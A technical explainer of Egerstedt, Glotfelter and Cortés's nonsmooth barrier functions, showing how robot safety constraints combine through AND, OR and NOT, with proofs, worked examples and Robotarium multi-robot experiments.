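# Magnus Egerstedt's nonsmooth barrier functions: combining safety constraints with Boolean logic

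## Barrier functions and how AND, OR and NOT combine them

In control theory, a barrier function is used to keep a machine within safe limits. It is a function h of the machine's state (for a small ground robot, its position) that is at least zero exactly when the state is safe, so a controller that never lets h drop below zero keeps the machine safe. There is usually more than one safety rule. A robot may have to avoid every obstacle and also stay in radio range of one base station or another. Glotfelter, Cortés and Egerstedt (2017), in *Nonsmooth Barrier Functions With Applications to Multi-Robot Systems*, extended the theory so that an engineer can write one function per requirement, combine the functions with the Boolean operators AND, OR and NOT, and still prove that the robot obeys the combination. The combined function is called "nonsmooth" because it generally has corners, where its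 slope changes abruptly.

Magnus Egerstedt, who works on control theory and swarm robotics, was on the Georgia Institute of Technology faculty during this research. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Leadership* page lists him as the university's executive vice chancellor and provost since 2 March 2026. Paul Glotfelter was his doctoral student and collected the work in his thesis, *Specification Composition and Controller Synthesis for Robotic Systems* (Glotfelter, 2019). Jorge Cortés, of the University of California San Diego, often collaborated with Glotfelter and sat on his thesis committee.

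Much of the work served the Robotarium, a testbed of small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech that outsiders use by uploading their own programs. Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues (2016), in *The Robotarium*, set out to protect the hardware even from untrustworthy or malicious users. When the full-size laboratory opened in August 2017, the team told Maderer (2017), in the Georgia Tech news article *Robotarium*, that they had worried someone might deliberately upload code to make the robots demolish each other. They therefore used software to "wrap a virtual barrier around each machine". Such software receives velocity commands but no information about the experiment's purpose, so it has to prevent collisions while changing the commands as little as possible.

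### One rule and the condition that protects it

The safe set is the set of states where h is at least zero. The aim is forward invariance, meaning that every motion that starts in the safe set stays in it. The test for it is a limit on how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The rate function α is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = h. Deep inside the safe set, h is large and the condition allows it to fall quickly. The permitted rate of decrease shrinks closer to the edge, and at the edge, where h = 0, h may not fall.

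Comparing h with a second quantity, z, shows why this condition protects the machine for all time. The quantity z starts at the same value as h and falls as fast as the condition permits, so dz/dt = −α(z). If α is locally Lipschitz (it has no infinitely steep stretches), solutions of this equation cannot cross. The constant z = 0 is a solution, so a z that starts above zero never falls below it. At any given value, h falls no faster than z, so h never drops below z. With α(h) = h, this gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−t).

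So the robot stays safe at all future times if the controller passes a check on the present state and velocity at every state the robot visits. Model predictive control, a common alternative, simulates the motion over a future interval before each decision. Barrier functions do not need this simulation, which Glotfelter considers a computational advantage.

### The smallest change to a command

The condition becomes easy to compute for control-affine systems, those whose velocity has the form f(x) + g(x)u, with the control input u entering linearly. By the chain rule dh/dt = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), where ∇h is the gradient of h. At a known state x everything in this expression except u is a fixed number, and the barrier condition is a linear inequality in u. The controller can therefore take the desired input u_des and solve

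minimise |u − u_des|² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

A quadratic program (QP) has a quadratic cost and linear constraints, and standard solvers can solve small QPs in milliseconds. When the desired input already satisfies the inequality, the solution is that input.

Suppose a point robot moves in the plane with its velocity as the input, so f = 0 and g is the identity. An obstacle fills the unit circle around the origin, which gives the barrier function h(x) = |x|² − 1 with gradient 2x. At the point (2, 0), h equals 3 and its gradient is (4, 0). With α(h) = h, the condition becomes 4u₁ ≥ −3, where u₁ is the horizontal velocity. If the desired input is (−2, 0), straight at the obstacle, the QP returns (−0.75, 0). If the desired input is (−2, 1), the QP returns (−0.75, 1), leaving the vertical velocity unchanged.

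If the command (−2, 0) persists, the barrier function decays as 3e^(−t). At t = 5 the robot is at about (1.01, 0), still outside the circle and moving slowly toward it. A steeper rate function delays the intervention. With α(h) = 10h, the command passes unchanged at (2, 0), and the robot starts braking only near (1.22, 0).

In the Robotarium, Pickem and colleagues applied the same program to the velocities of all the robots together. Each pair of robots i and j has the function |x_i − x_j|² − D², where D is the minimum separation, and further constraints cover the walls and the top speed. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of robots. Solving the program once took 5.6 milliseconds for 10 robots and 78 milliseconds for 100, which is too slow for a system that updates 30 times a second. When each robot considered only its neighbours, the time for 100 robots fell to 5.4 milliseconds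 per robot. The filter was on by default, but users could bypass it if their code scored high enough on safety in a batch of simulated runs.

The testbed used this heavily. *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt, 2019) reports hundreds of users and thousands of experiments. A later paper, *The Robotarium: Automation of a Remotely Accessible, Multi-Robot Testbed*, reports that 0.76% of the 3,402 experiments submitted during one year of autonomous operation failed and needed a person to step in. That low rate is due to new robots and new software as well as the barrier functions.

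### Products and sums

When rules are joined only by AND, the engineer can add one inequality to the QP for each rule, as in the Robotarium. This method does not work for OR. Suppose the point robot must stay within distance 3 of radio station A at (−2, 0) or within distance 3 of radio station B at (2, 0). The barrier functions are 9 − |x − A|² and 9 − |x − B|². At (2, 0) the robot is at station B, so B's function equals 9 and the rule holds, even though A's function equals −7. But an inequality for A's function would require −8u₁ ≥ 7, or u₁ ≤ −0.875, while the obstacle inequality requires u₁ ≥ −0.75. No velocity satisfies both, so the QP has no solution at a point where the robot is breaking no rule.

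*Multi-objective Compositions for Collision-Free Connectivity Maintenance in Teams of Mobile Robots* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) combines constraints into a single function because, as more separate constraints are added, it becomes unclear whether they have a common solution. It replaces each function h with B = max(h, 0), which is positive on the safe states and zero everywhere else. AND is then the product B₁B₂, which is positive only where both factors are. OR is the sum B₁ + B₂, which is positive where at least one term is.

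They applied this to robots that control their acceleration and so cannot stop instantly. Let d be the distance between two robots, d′ its rate of change, a the largest acceleration and D_s the minimum separation. The collision function is 2√(a(d − D_s)) + d′, which is positive as long as full braking by both robots can still keep them more than D_s apart. The corresponding connectivity function, for robots drifting apart, is 2√(a(D_c − d)) − d′, where D_c is the communication range. Multiplying the collision functions of all pairs by the connectivity functions of the required links gives one function for the whole team. If the team may switch between several communication networks, the connectivity part becomes a sum of products, one for each permitted network.

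A QP with this single barrier inequality then corrects the output of any task controller. Wang and colleagues prove that some input u always satisfies the inequality, but in the main case the proof uses only the fact that u has a nonzero coefficient in it. That is enough if accelerations are unlimited, but their QP also caps accelerations, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the QP has a solution.

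The experiments used four Khepera robots, each with three waypoints to visit in order, placed so that the robots would collide on the way. The minimum separation was 0.15 metres and the communication range 0.6 metres. With the collision functions alone, the robots reached every waypoint without touching, but the team sometimes split into two disconnected groups. In the second run, the function also required robots 2 and 3 to stay linked, and robots 1 and 4 each to stay linked to 2 or 3. All the rules held throughout, but the team missed its final set of waypoints because robot 1 could reach its own only by losing contact with both 2 and 3. The rules take precedence over the task, so this was the right outcome, and no method of composition could have both kept the rules and completed the task.

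Glotfelter notes that the products and sums lose both robustness and the edge of the safe set. To see the loss of robustness, suppose a disturbance pushes the point robot to (0.5, 0), inside the obstacle. The uncut function |x|² − 1 equals −0.75 there and its gradient is (1, 0), so the barrier condition becomes u₁ ≥ 0.75, which drives the robot back out. The cut-off function is zero all around that point, so its condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which every velocity satisfies, and nothing returns the robot to safety. This matters in practice because Emam and colleagues list wheel slip and lost data packets among the disturbances that barrier functions had yet to handle in real time. The edge is lost because the 2016 guarantee keeps the system strictly inside the safe set, where B > 0, and excludes states that only just satisfy the rule. Wang and colleagues also noted that their set-up had no clear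 NOT. Their functions are never negative, so adding a minus sign does not swap the safe and unsafe states.

### Minimum, maximum and a minus sign

The nonsmooth construction leaves the component functions uncut and combines them as follows.

| Rule | Combined function | At least zero when |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ AND h₂ | min(h₁, h₂) | both functions are at least zero |
| h₁ OR h₂ | max(h₁, h₂) | at least one function is at least zero |
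| NOT h | −h | h is zero or negative |

De Morgan's laws, which turn an OR into an AND by negating both inputs and the result, still hold because max(h₁, h₂) = −min(−h₁, −h₂). The only difference from ordinary Boolean logic is that h = 0 satisfies both a rule and its negation. This is harmless when h measures a distance, and it means that the safe set always includes its boundary.

In *Boolean Composability of Constraints and Control Synthesis for Multi-Robot Systems*, Glotfelter, Cortés and Egerstedt use all three operators in one rule for a team of leaders and followers. The function |x_i − x_j|² − δ² represents the constraint that robots i and j stay at least a distance δ apart. Putting a minus sign in front applies NOT and gives the constraint that follower i stays within distance δ of leader j. An OR over the leaders requires a follower to be close to at least one leader, and an AND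 over the followers requires this of every follower. Further ANDs add the collision rules.

The station functions of the point robot are negations in just this sense, and its full rule is

h = min(|x|² − 1, max(9 − |x − A|², 9 − |x − B|²)).

At (2, 0) the maximum of −7 and 9 is 9, and the minimum of 3 and 9 is 3. The obstacle function sets the value of h, so its gradient enters the QP, and the solution is again (−0.75, 0). The QP no longer includes station A's impossible constraint, because the maximum discards a function that the rule does not require.

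This selection also creates corners, because the graph of a minimum or maximum folds wherever it switches from one component to another. At (0, 2) the robot is equally far from both stations. Their functions tie at 1, below the obstacle's 3, so h = 1. Close to that point, along the horizontal line x₂ = 2, h equals 1 + 4|x₁| − x₁², a V with slope −4 on the left and +4 on the right. At (0, 2), station A's function has gradient (−4, −4) and station B's has (4, −4), but h has no gradient. An AND folds the other way, into a ridge. At (3, 0) the obstacle function and station B's function tie at 8. As x₁ increases, h rises towards that point with slope 6 and falls beyond it with slope −2.

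The 2016 sums are smooth at (0, 2) because the two sideways slopes cancel. But they have folds along the part of each station's circle that lies inside the other circle, where the cut-off function reaches zero.

The corners form thin curves, but they can't be ignored, because a robot can stay on one for its whole trip. For example, a robot at (0, 2) with velocity (0, 1) travels along the line x₁ = 0, always equally far from both stations, and ∇h does not exist anywhere on its path. The ordinary barrier condition depends on ∇h, so it is undefined there. The controller can instead impose the inequalities of both stations at once. The proof for functions with corners shows that this is safe, though it is somewhat more cautious than necessary when the operator is OR.

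## Guaranteeing safety when the combined function has corners

The barrier condition uses the gradient of h, which does not exist at a corner. In 2017 Glotfelter and colleagues instead used the generalized gradient, a set of vectors that the mathematician Frank Clarke had introduced in the 1970s. At a given point, this set contains every limit that the gradient of h can reach as one approaches the point through places where h has a gradient, along with all weighted averages of those limits. Where h is smooth, it contains only the ordinary gradient.

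A minimum or maximum of smooth functions is locally Lipschitz, so it has a generalized gradient everywhere. At (0, 2), where the functions for the two radio stations are equal, the generalized gradient is the segment between their gradients (−4, −4) and (4, −4), or all vectors (s, −4) with s from −4 to 4.

The 2017 result also replaces the robot's single velocity at a state x with a set F(x) of possible velocities. This makes the system a differential inclusion, and a motion solves it if the velocity belongs to F(x) at almost every moment. Each set must be nonempty, closed, bounded and convex, and the sets at states very close to x may extend only slightly beyond F(x). These conditions guarantee at least one motion from every state, but there may be several, so forward invariance now has to hold for all of them. Each set contains just one velocity if the controller is continuous, but a controller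 that jumps needs larger sets.

### The 2017 theorem

Suppose that for some locally Lipschitz rate function α,

z·v ≥ −α(h(x))

at every state x, for every z in the generalized gradient and every v in F(x). Then every motion that starts in the safe set stays in it.

The proof follows the value of h along a motion. A motion is the integral of its velocity, and h has bounded slopes, so h along the motion is also the integral of its own rate of change. Without this property, called absolute continuity, a function's rate of change may not account for its total change, even if the rate exists at almost every moment. The Cantor function, for example, climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere.

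The chain rule can be replaced by a weaker fact: at almost every moment, dh/dt equals one of the products z·v. This is because the change in h over a short step equals the step multiplied by a generalized gradient from somewhere along it. Every product is at least −α(h), so dh/dt is too. The comparison argument for smooth barrier functions still works despite the exceptional moments, so h stays at or above zero.

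Glotfelter adds that a similar argument covers a robot that starts outside the safe set. In that case, h rises towards zero and the robot returns to the set, although the proof may need further assumptions about h.

As stated, the theorem requires infinitely many checks at a corner, but a few are enough when h is a minimum or maximum of smooth functions. The generalized gradient then lies within the weighted averages of the gradients of the active components, which are those whose value equals h. The inner product of two weighted averages is a weighted average of the inner products of the original vectors. So if each active gradient passes the check with each of the original velocities, every average passes too.

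At (0, 2), this leaves one inequality per station. With α(h) = h and h = 1, the inequalities are −4u₁ − 4u₂ ≥ −1 and 4u₁ − 4u₂ ≥ −1, which together give u₂ ≤ 0.25 − |u₁|. If the desired velocity is (0, 1), which leads straight up between the stations and out of range of both, the QP returns (0, 0.25).

### Eight robots and a list of 44 constraints

In the first experiment, eight Robotarium robots drove to assigned goals past two circular obstacles. The rule was a pure AND of 44 component functions: |x_i − x_j|² − 0.04² for each of the 28 pairs of robots, and |x_i − o_k|² − 0.1² for each of the 16 combinations of a robot and an obstacle centre o_k. The task controller ignored collisions and set each robot's velocity to the vector from its position to its goal. A QP then made the smallest correction that satisfied the barrier conditions, with α(h) = 1000h³.

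For a pure AND, the QP simply lists every constraint:

∇h_i(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h_i(x)) for every component i.

An active component has h_i = h, so the list always includes the inequalities that the theorem requires. No inequality enters or leaves the list, which helps keep the controller continuous, as the proof assumes. To ensure this continuity, the proof also assumes that at every state some input strictly satisfies all the inequalities. The team reported that this assumption held during the run.

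The robots reached their goals, and h stayed positive, ranging from roughly 0.004 to 0.012 over about 15 seconds. A value of 0.004 means no two robots were closer than about 0.075, nearly twice the required distance. Such small values are not a concern, because the cubic rate function lets h fall quickly at first and then very slowly. If h starts at 0.01, the theorem guarantees only that h is at least 0.005 after 15 seconds.

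The run was a modest test of the new theory, because an engineer could have written the same 44 inequalities without forming the minimum. The robots also have two wheels and can't move sideways, so a separate transformation converted the QP's velocities into forward speeds and turning rates. The theorem doesn't cover that step, because it was applied here to a model in which robots can move in any direction.

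### How a controller that jumps can fail

When a rule contains an OR, the QP can't include the complete list of inequalities, as the two radio stations showed. It has to select inequalities according to the state, and its solution can jump when the selection changes.

When a controller's output jumps, the equation of motion may have no solution in the ordinary sense. Glotfelter gives the example of a point on a line whose velocity is 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else. A point that starts at 0 can't stay there, because its velocity there is 1, and can't leave, because its velocity anywhere else is 0.

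The mathematician Aleksei Filippov addressed this by defining the possible velocities at each state as the limits of the velocities at nearby states, together with all weighted averages of those limits. His definition ignores anything that happens only on a set of zero area (or, on a line, zero length). In the example, only velocity 0 remains and the point stays where it is. Glotfelter argues that this removes only features with no physical meaning. It also produces a differential inclusion that the 2017 theorem covers, as long as the controller is measurable and locally bounded, which are very weak requirements.

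The theorem then requires more than checking each state against the input chosen there. Suppose a robot at position (x, y) must stay on or above the V-shaped line y = |x|. The barrier function is h = y − |x|, which is the minimum of y + x and y − x. The controller applies the velocity (1, −1) when x < 0 and (−1, −1) when x > 0, and it stops the robot when x = 0.

- On the left, h has gradient (1, 1), and its product with (1, −1) is 0.
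- On the right, h has gradient (−1, 1), and its product with (−1, −1) is 0.
- On the line, both gradients are active, and their products with (0, 0) are 0.

In the safe set, −α(h) is never positive, so the controller passes the pointwise check at every safe state. But the line x = 0 has no area, so the stop command there has no effect in Filippov's construction. The controller pushes the robot onto the line from both sides, and the only weighted average of the two velocities that keeps it there is (0, −1). A robot that starts at (0, 1) therefore slides down at speed 1 and leaves the safe set after one time unit.

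A real robot would zigzag across the line. While it returns to the line, it moves parallel to the edge of the safe set and h stays constant. Each time it crosses, it keeps its old velocity until the controller next updates, and during that overshoot h falls at rate 2. The overshoots take up half the time, so h falls at an average rate of 1.

The theorem detects the problem because, on the line, it takes the product of every active gradient with every nearby velocity. The product of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is −2, which is below −α(h) once h is small. Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortes (2024), in *Safety-Critical Control of Discontinuous Systems with Nonsmooth Safe Sets*, use a less strict condition that applies only to velocities with the same product with every generalized gradient, since all the active components must change at the same rate while a robot stays on a corner. Here only (0, −1) qualifies.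 Its product is −1, so the controller fails this condition too.

A QP can produce the same failure from a constant command. Suppose the desired velocity is (0, −1) everywhere and the QP imposes only the active component's inequality. Just above the tip of the V, the QP returns about (0.5, −0.5) on the left and (−0.5, −0.5) on the right, and the robot slides out at about half the desired speed. Alyaseen and colleagues showed that QPs limited to the active components are generally unsafe for systems whose dynamics are also discontinuous, for example because of friction. Choosing one of the tied components doesn't help either. In *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions* (2026), Kamaldar finds a single valid gradient at each corner with very little computation, but notes that enforcing it alone does not guarantee safety.

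### The almost-active set

In 2018 Glotfelter and colleagues solved this by making the QP impose each inequality slightly before its component becomes active. For a margin ε > 0, the almost-active set at a state x is

I_ε(x) = {i : |h_i(x) − h(x)| ≤ ε}.

The QP imposes ∇h_i(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)) for every component i in this set. These constraints are finitely many linear inequalities, so the problem remains a QP. The set excludes components whose values are far from h, so the distant station A still doesn't constrain a robot beside station B.

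The proof depends on the lemma that a component active at x is almost active at every state sufficiently close to x. Both h_i and h are continuous, so each stays within ε/2 of its value at x throughout some small ball around x. They are equal at x, so they differ by at most ε within the ball.

Now take any velocity v that Filippov's construction collects at x as a limit. It is the limit of velocities that the QP produced at states x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, which approach x. From some point on, these states all lie in the small ball, so the QP at each of them imposed the inequality of component i. For those states,

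∇h_i(x_j)·(f(x_j) + g(x_j)u(x_j)) + α(h(x_j)) ≥ 0.

The gradient ∇h_i, the rate function and h are all continuous, so the left side converges to ∇h_i(x)·v + α(h(x)). This limit is at least zero because every term in the sequence is. The inequality therefore holds for every active gradient paired with every limiting velocity. It also holds for their averages, so the 2017 theorem applies. The controller may be discontinuous, provided it is measurable and locally bounded and the QP has a solution at every state.

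In the V-shaped example, the two components differ by 2|x|, so both are almost active in a strip of width ε around the line x = 0. There the QP imposes both inequalities, which together require the vertical velocity to be at least |u₁| − α(h), where u₁ is the horizontal velocity. At h = 0 this rules out downward motion. Any average of velocities that satisfy both inequalities also satisfies them, so averaging can't produce downward motion there either.

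Suppose the old inputs are now the desired inputs, and α(h) = h. For h between 0 and 2, the QP changes (1, −1) to (h/2, −h/2) on the left of the strip and (−1, −1) to (−h/2, −h/2) on the right. The controller still jumps and the robot still slides down the line, but at speed h/2, so its height falls as e^(−t/2) and never reaches zero. With the constant command (0, −1), the QP returns (0, −h) within the strip once h is below 1, and the height falls as e^(−t).

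The proof holds for any positive ε, but in practice its size also affects how smoothly the robot moves. *Non-smooth Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2023) adapts the almost-active set to systems with random disturbances, partly because rapid switching between opposing inputs is unsuitable for hardware. Enforcing the neighbouring constraints on both sides of a corner reduces the difference between the inputs there.

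Later authors use the same argument in different methods. Kamaldar proves safety by imposing every constraint whose value is within a margin δ of the minimum. *Exact-Safe MPPI* (2026), which combines barrier functions with a controller that samples possible motions, uses the same continuity step to show that every Filippov solution stays safe.

### Leaders and followers

The 2018 experiment put the leader-follower rule, which contains an OR, on real robots. Robots 1 and 2 were leaders with goals to reach, robots 3, 4 and 5 were followers, and the arena held two obstacles. The complete rule was

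h = h_col AND h_obs AND h_con,

with these parts:

- h_col is the AND, over all 10 pairs of robots, of |x_i − x_j|² − 0.08².
- h_obs is the AND, over all 10 combinations of a robot and an obstacle, of |x_i − o_k|² − 0.1².
- h_con is the AND, over the three followers i, of (NOT(|x_i − x_1|² − 0.35²) OR NOT(|x_i − x_2|² − 0.35²)).

In total there are 26 component functions. A follower may change leaders on the way.

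The rate function was again 1000h³, and ε was 0.007. Because the functions contain squared distances, this margin means that when h is close to zero, the QP includes every pair of robots less than about 0.116 apart, although the minimum separation is 0.08. Each leader's desired velocity was the vector from its position to its goal. The paper specifies no task command for the followers. Their desired velocity was probably zero, in which case only the QP moved them. The QP can preserve a link by slowing the leader, moving the follower with it, or both.

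The leaders reached their goals and h stayed positive throughout, so no robot broke a rule. The forward speeds and turning rates jumped repeatedly, as the theory allows. This was a harder test than the eight-robot run, because imposing all 26 inequalities at once would have required every follower to stay near both leaders.

The published definition and proof cover a single AND or a single OR, but the rule in this experiment has ORs inside an AND. The team used an extension to nested formulas whose proof it had not yet published. The paper also reports no comparison run with only the active constraints. The experiment therefore shows that the method can run on real robots in real time, but it doesn't measure how much the almost-active set contributed to safety.

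## Nested rules, tasks and newly detected obstacles

In *A Nonsmooth Approach to Controller Synthesis for Boolean Specifications* (2020), Glotfelter, Cortés and Egerstedt published the missing proof, which covers any nesting of AND, OR and NOT. They also added the robots' tasks to the QP, which had previously only corrected the commands of a separate task controller.

### Choosing constraints in a nested rule

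The combined function h is continuous however deeply a rule nests its operators, and at every state its value equals that of one component function or its negative. The simplest almost-active set for h contains every component function or negative whose value lies within ε of h, regardless of the nesting. The earlier proof still works with this set, so the robot stays safe. But the set can include components that have no influence on h, and each of them adds a needless constraint to the QP.

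The leader-follower rule, with its link range of 0.35, minimum separation of 0.08 and ε of 0.007, shows how much of a drawback this can be. Suppose a follower is 0.10 from leader 1 and 0.34 from leader 2. Its collision function with leader 1 is then 0.0036. Suppose also that this is the lowest value in the whole AND, so h = 0.0036. The follower's link function is 0.1125 for leader 1 and 0.0069 for leader 2.

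The flat list includes the link to leader 2, because 0.0069 is within 0.007 of 0.0036. With the rate function 1000h³, the QP would limit the growth of the distance between the follower and leader 2 to less than 0.0001 per second. The follower and leader 2 could therefore hardly separate, even though the follower is well within range of leader 1 and does not need leader 2.

Glotfelter and colleagues avoid this with a recursive algorithm, which works through the rule from the outside in:

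1. If the expression is a single component function, return that component.
2. If the expression is NOT applied to a smaller expression, run the algorithm on the smaller expression and reverse the sign of every component it returns.
3. If the expression is an AND or an OR, evaluate the smaller expressions that it joins. Keep those whose values are within ε of the value of the whole, run the algorithm on each of them, and merge the results.

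If the rule is (h₁ AND h₂) OR h₃, and the three components have the values 1.02, −3 and 1 at some state, then the AND has the value −3 and the OR has the value 1. With ε = 0.05, a flat list contains h₁ and h₃, since both are within 0.05 of 1. The algorithm first compares the two sides of the OR with 1. It discards the entire AND because −3 is too far away, and returns only h₃. This is correct because h₂ keeps the AND near −3 during a small movement, so h₁ can't affect the result.

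In the leader-follower example, the follower's OR has the value 0.1125, far from h = 0.0036, so the algorithm discards it and neither link enters the QP.

The shorter list is still sufficient for the safety proof. At any state x, the components that determine the generalized gradient are among those reached by following exact ties down through the nested rule. An expression ties with the AND or OR containing it when the two have equal values at x. These values are continuous, so each tied pair differs by at most ε throughout some ball around x. A rule has finitely many levels, so the smallest of these balls works for all of them. Inside that ball, the algorithm always returns the components that determine the gradient at x, as the almost-active set must.

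A shorter list also saves computing time. For standard solvers, the time to solve a QP grows roughly as the cube of the total number of constraints and inputs.

Other researchers have applied this part of the theory to shapes with corners. *Optimization-free Smooth Control Barrier Function for Polygonal Collision Avoidance* (2025) uses the piecewise structure of nested minimums and maximums to show that its collision function for two polygons is locally Lipschitz. *A Control Barrier Function Composition Approach for Multi-Agent Systems in Marine Applications* (2024) uses two margins, one for the Boolean formula and one for switching between the hyperplanes that define some of the formula's components.

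The recursive algorithm still imposes both sides of an OR when their values are close. Kamaldar proves that for an AND of ORs, the QP only needs to impose the component that the computer's comparison selects within each OR whose value is near the minimum.

### Lyapunov functions for tasks

The safety proof in the earlier experiments did not guarantee that the robots would finish their tasks. A robot could have stopped behind an obstacle forever without breaking any rule. To add this guarantee, Glotfelter and colleagues describe each goal with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero on the set of goal states and positive everywhere else. For a robot at position x that must visit the point p, a suitable choice is V(x) = |x − p|².

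The controller has to make V fall. At every state x, for every z in the generalized gradient of V and every possible velocity v, the condition is

z·v ≤ −p(V(x)),

where p is here a continuous function that is zero at zero and positive for positive values. With p(V) = V, for example, V falls at least as fast as e^(−t). Every Filippov solution then approaches the goal set, wherever it starts. The definition also requires the states with V below any given value to form a bounded set, so a robot can't wander off to infinity while V falls.

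The operators swap their formulas, because a barrier rule holds when its function is high enough and a goal is complete when its function has come down to zero:

| Goal | Combined function | Zero when |
|---|---|---|
| V₁ AND V₂ | max(V₁, V₂) | both functions are zero |
| V₁ OR V₂ | min(V₁, V₂) | at least one function is zero |

Joining two goals with AND makes sense only if some state completes both. If one robot had to be at two different points at once, the maximum would never reach zero.

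Lyapunov functions have no NOT operator. If V is a Lyapunov function, −V is not, because it is negative away from the goal. It is also zero at the same states as V, so negating V doesn't change the goal. The opposite of "be at p" is "be anywhere else", which is an unbounded region, and the definition excludes unbounded regions. An engineer who wants a robot to keep away from p can write that as a barrier function instead.

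These operators can leave a choice to the robots. Suppose robots 1 and 2 must visit crop patches p₁ and p₂, one robot at each, and it doesn't matter which robot goes where. With V_i,p = |x_i − p|², the goal is

(V₁,p₁ AND V₂,p₂) OR (V₁,p₂ AND V₂,p₁),

or, as a function,

V = min(max(V₁,p₁, V₂,p₂), max(V₁,p₂, V₂,p₁)).

For instance, suppose the patches are at 0 and 1 on a line, with robot 1 at 0.8 and robot 2 at 0.1. If robot 1 takes the patch at 0 and robot 2 takes the patch at 1, the larger squared distance is 0.81. If they swap patches, it is 0.04, so V = 0.04 and each robot heads for the patch nearer to it. V is based on the assignment that minimizes the longest trip, which isn't always the one with the shortest total distance.

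### One QP for goals and safety

Safety and task now enter the same QP. Glotfelter and colleagues used

minimise |u|²

subject to

∇h_i(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x)³ for every almost-active component of h,

∇V_i(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ −min(c, V(x)) for every almost-active component of V.

The recursive algorithm supplies both lists. The QP now computes the smallest input that is safe and makes enough progress, without using a desired velocity. If the QP has a solution at every state, and the resulting controller is measurable and locally bounded, the robots obey the rule and approach the goal.

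Glotfelter shows in the thesis that if the QP also caps the inputs and its cost has a unique minimum, its solution is measurable and bounded wherever it exists. Existence is harder to guarantee, and the 2020 proof assumes it. The team wrote that they believed their assumptions about the controller held in general but had not formally established this.

The two-patch example shows that they can fail close to the goal, even without any safety rule. Let ε = 0.05 and c = 0.3. The squared distances to the chosen patches are 0.04 and 0.01, so both are almost active, and the QP requires each to fall at a rate of at least V = 0.04. Robot 1 must therefore move at a speed of at least 0.1 and robot 2 at 0.2, although robot 2 is already nearer to its patch. Both squared distances keep falling at the same rate, so robot 2 arrives when V is still 0.03. As it approaches the patch, its required speed grows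 without limit. On the patch, the gradient of its function is zero, so no velocity satisfies the constraint.

This failure occurs because robot 2's constraint depends on V, which robot 1 determines. Replacing min(c, V) with min(c, V_i) in each constraint would remove this particular failure. The proof would still work, because V_i equals V whenever a component is active. The original version probably does little harm on real robots, because they have a top speed and V can keep falling as long as the farther robot makes progress.

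### Twelve robots in a simulated field

The experiment used 12 Robotarium robots, with pictures of corn projected onto the floor to mark 12 crop patches. A planner had already divided the robots into six pairs and given each pair two patches, one for each robot, in either order. The full goal used AND to combine the formula above for all six pairs, which allows 64 different assignments without listing them. The safety rule used AND to combine |x_i − x_j|² − d² for all 66 possible pairs of robots.

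The team chose the following parameters:

- d = 0.15 is the diameter of a robot.
- γ = 10000 sets how quickly robots may approach each other. A larger value allows a faster approach.
- c = 0.3 limits how fast V has to fall, which keeps the required speeds within the robots' abilities.
- ε = 0.05 is the margin for both lists.

The cap c matters most at the start. A robot 2 metres from its patch has V = 4 and would have to drive at 1 metre per second without the cap, but the Robotarium's robots reach only about 0.4. The cap lowers the required speed to 0.075 metres per second. For the robot that sets V, the required speed peaks at about 0.27 metres per second, when the robot is 0.55 metres from its patch.

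Because a real controller updates at intervals, a larger ε helps bring each constraint into the QP early enough. With ε = 0.05, when h is near zero, the QP includes every pair of robots less than about 0.27 metres apart. A smaller ε would leave fewer constraints in the QP.

All 12 robots reached a permitted patch. The barrier function stayed positive, so no robots collided, and V fell to zero. V rose slightly a few times before reaching zero, which should not happen under the theory. Glotfelter and colleagues attribute these rises to disturbances such as network latency and wheel slip, and report that V strictly decreased in simulation. Selecting the constraints took almost no time, and solving the QP took milliseconds.

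The safety rule in this run was again a plain AND, so the recursive algorithm mattered only for the goal, where a flat list could have required a robot to approach both of its pair's patches at once. The run shows that the controller can assign robots to patches and avoid collisions in real time. It doesn't prove that goals and safety rules are always compatible, and the team could confirm their compatibility only by experiment.

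### Obstacles that appear in a laser scan

In all these experiments the controller had information about every obstacle from the start. A robot that relies on a laser scanner receives new information about its surroundings with each scan, and its barrier function changes abruptly when the scan arrives. *Hybrid Nonsmooth Barrier Functions With Applications to Provably Safe and Composable Collision Avoidance* (Glotfelter, Buckley and Egerstedt, 2019) extended the theory to functions that jump in this way. "Hybrid" refers to the mixture of continuous motion and sudden changes.

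Between two scans the function doesn't jump, so the 2017 theorem applies. The new theorem extends the result across scans. If the controller satisfies the barrier condition between scans, and the robot is inside the new function's safe set at each scan, then the robot is safe at all times. The rate function and the controller may differ from one interval to the next, and the scans need not be evenly spaced, as long as there are only finitely many in any finite time.

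The condition on the jumps is an assumption about the world that no controller can enforce. If an obstacle suddenly appears too close to the robot, the robot is already outside the new safe set. With an ordinary barrier function, a robot outside the safe set converges back to it, but that guarantee is lost here because each new scan can undo the robot's progress.

The algorithm needs neither a map nor any recognition of objects. A scan returns a finite set of points m_i, and each point gets its own component function, |x − m_i|² − d², where d is now the required distance from an obstacle. The combined function h is the minimum over all the points. The algorithm keeps only the points whose functions are within ε of h and solves a QP for the input closest to the desired one, subject to

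2(x − m_i)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

for each point that remains. When the next scan arrives, the algorithm starts again with the new points.

Turning a two-wheeled robot on the spot doesn't move its centre. If x were the centre, the turning rate would therefore drop out of the constraints, and the QP could avoid an obstacle only by changing the forward speed. The team instead applied the constraints to a point a distance l ahead of the wheel axle, because that point moves sideways when the robot turns. If the robot has radius r and d is at least r + l, keeping that point at least d from an obstacle keeps the robot's centre at least r from it.

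The distances depend only on where the points are relative to the robot, so the robot doesn't have to know its position in the room. It can use its wheel encoders to update the relative positions between scans. In the test, the team left out this update and assumed the robot moved very little between scans.

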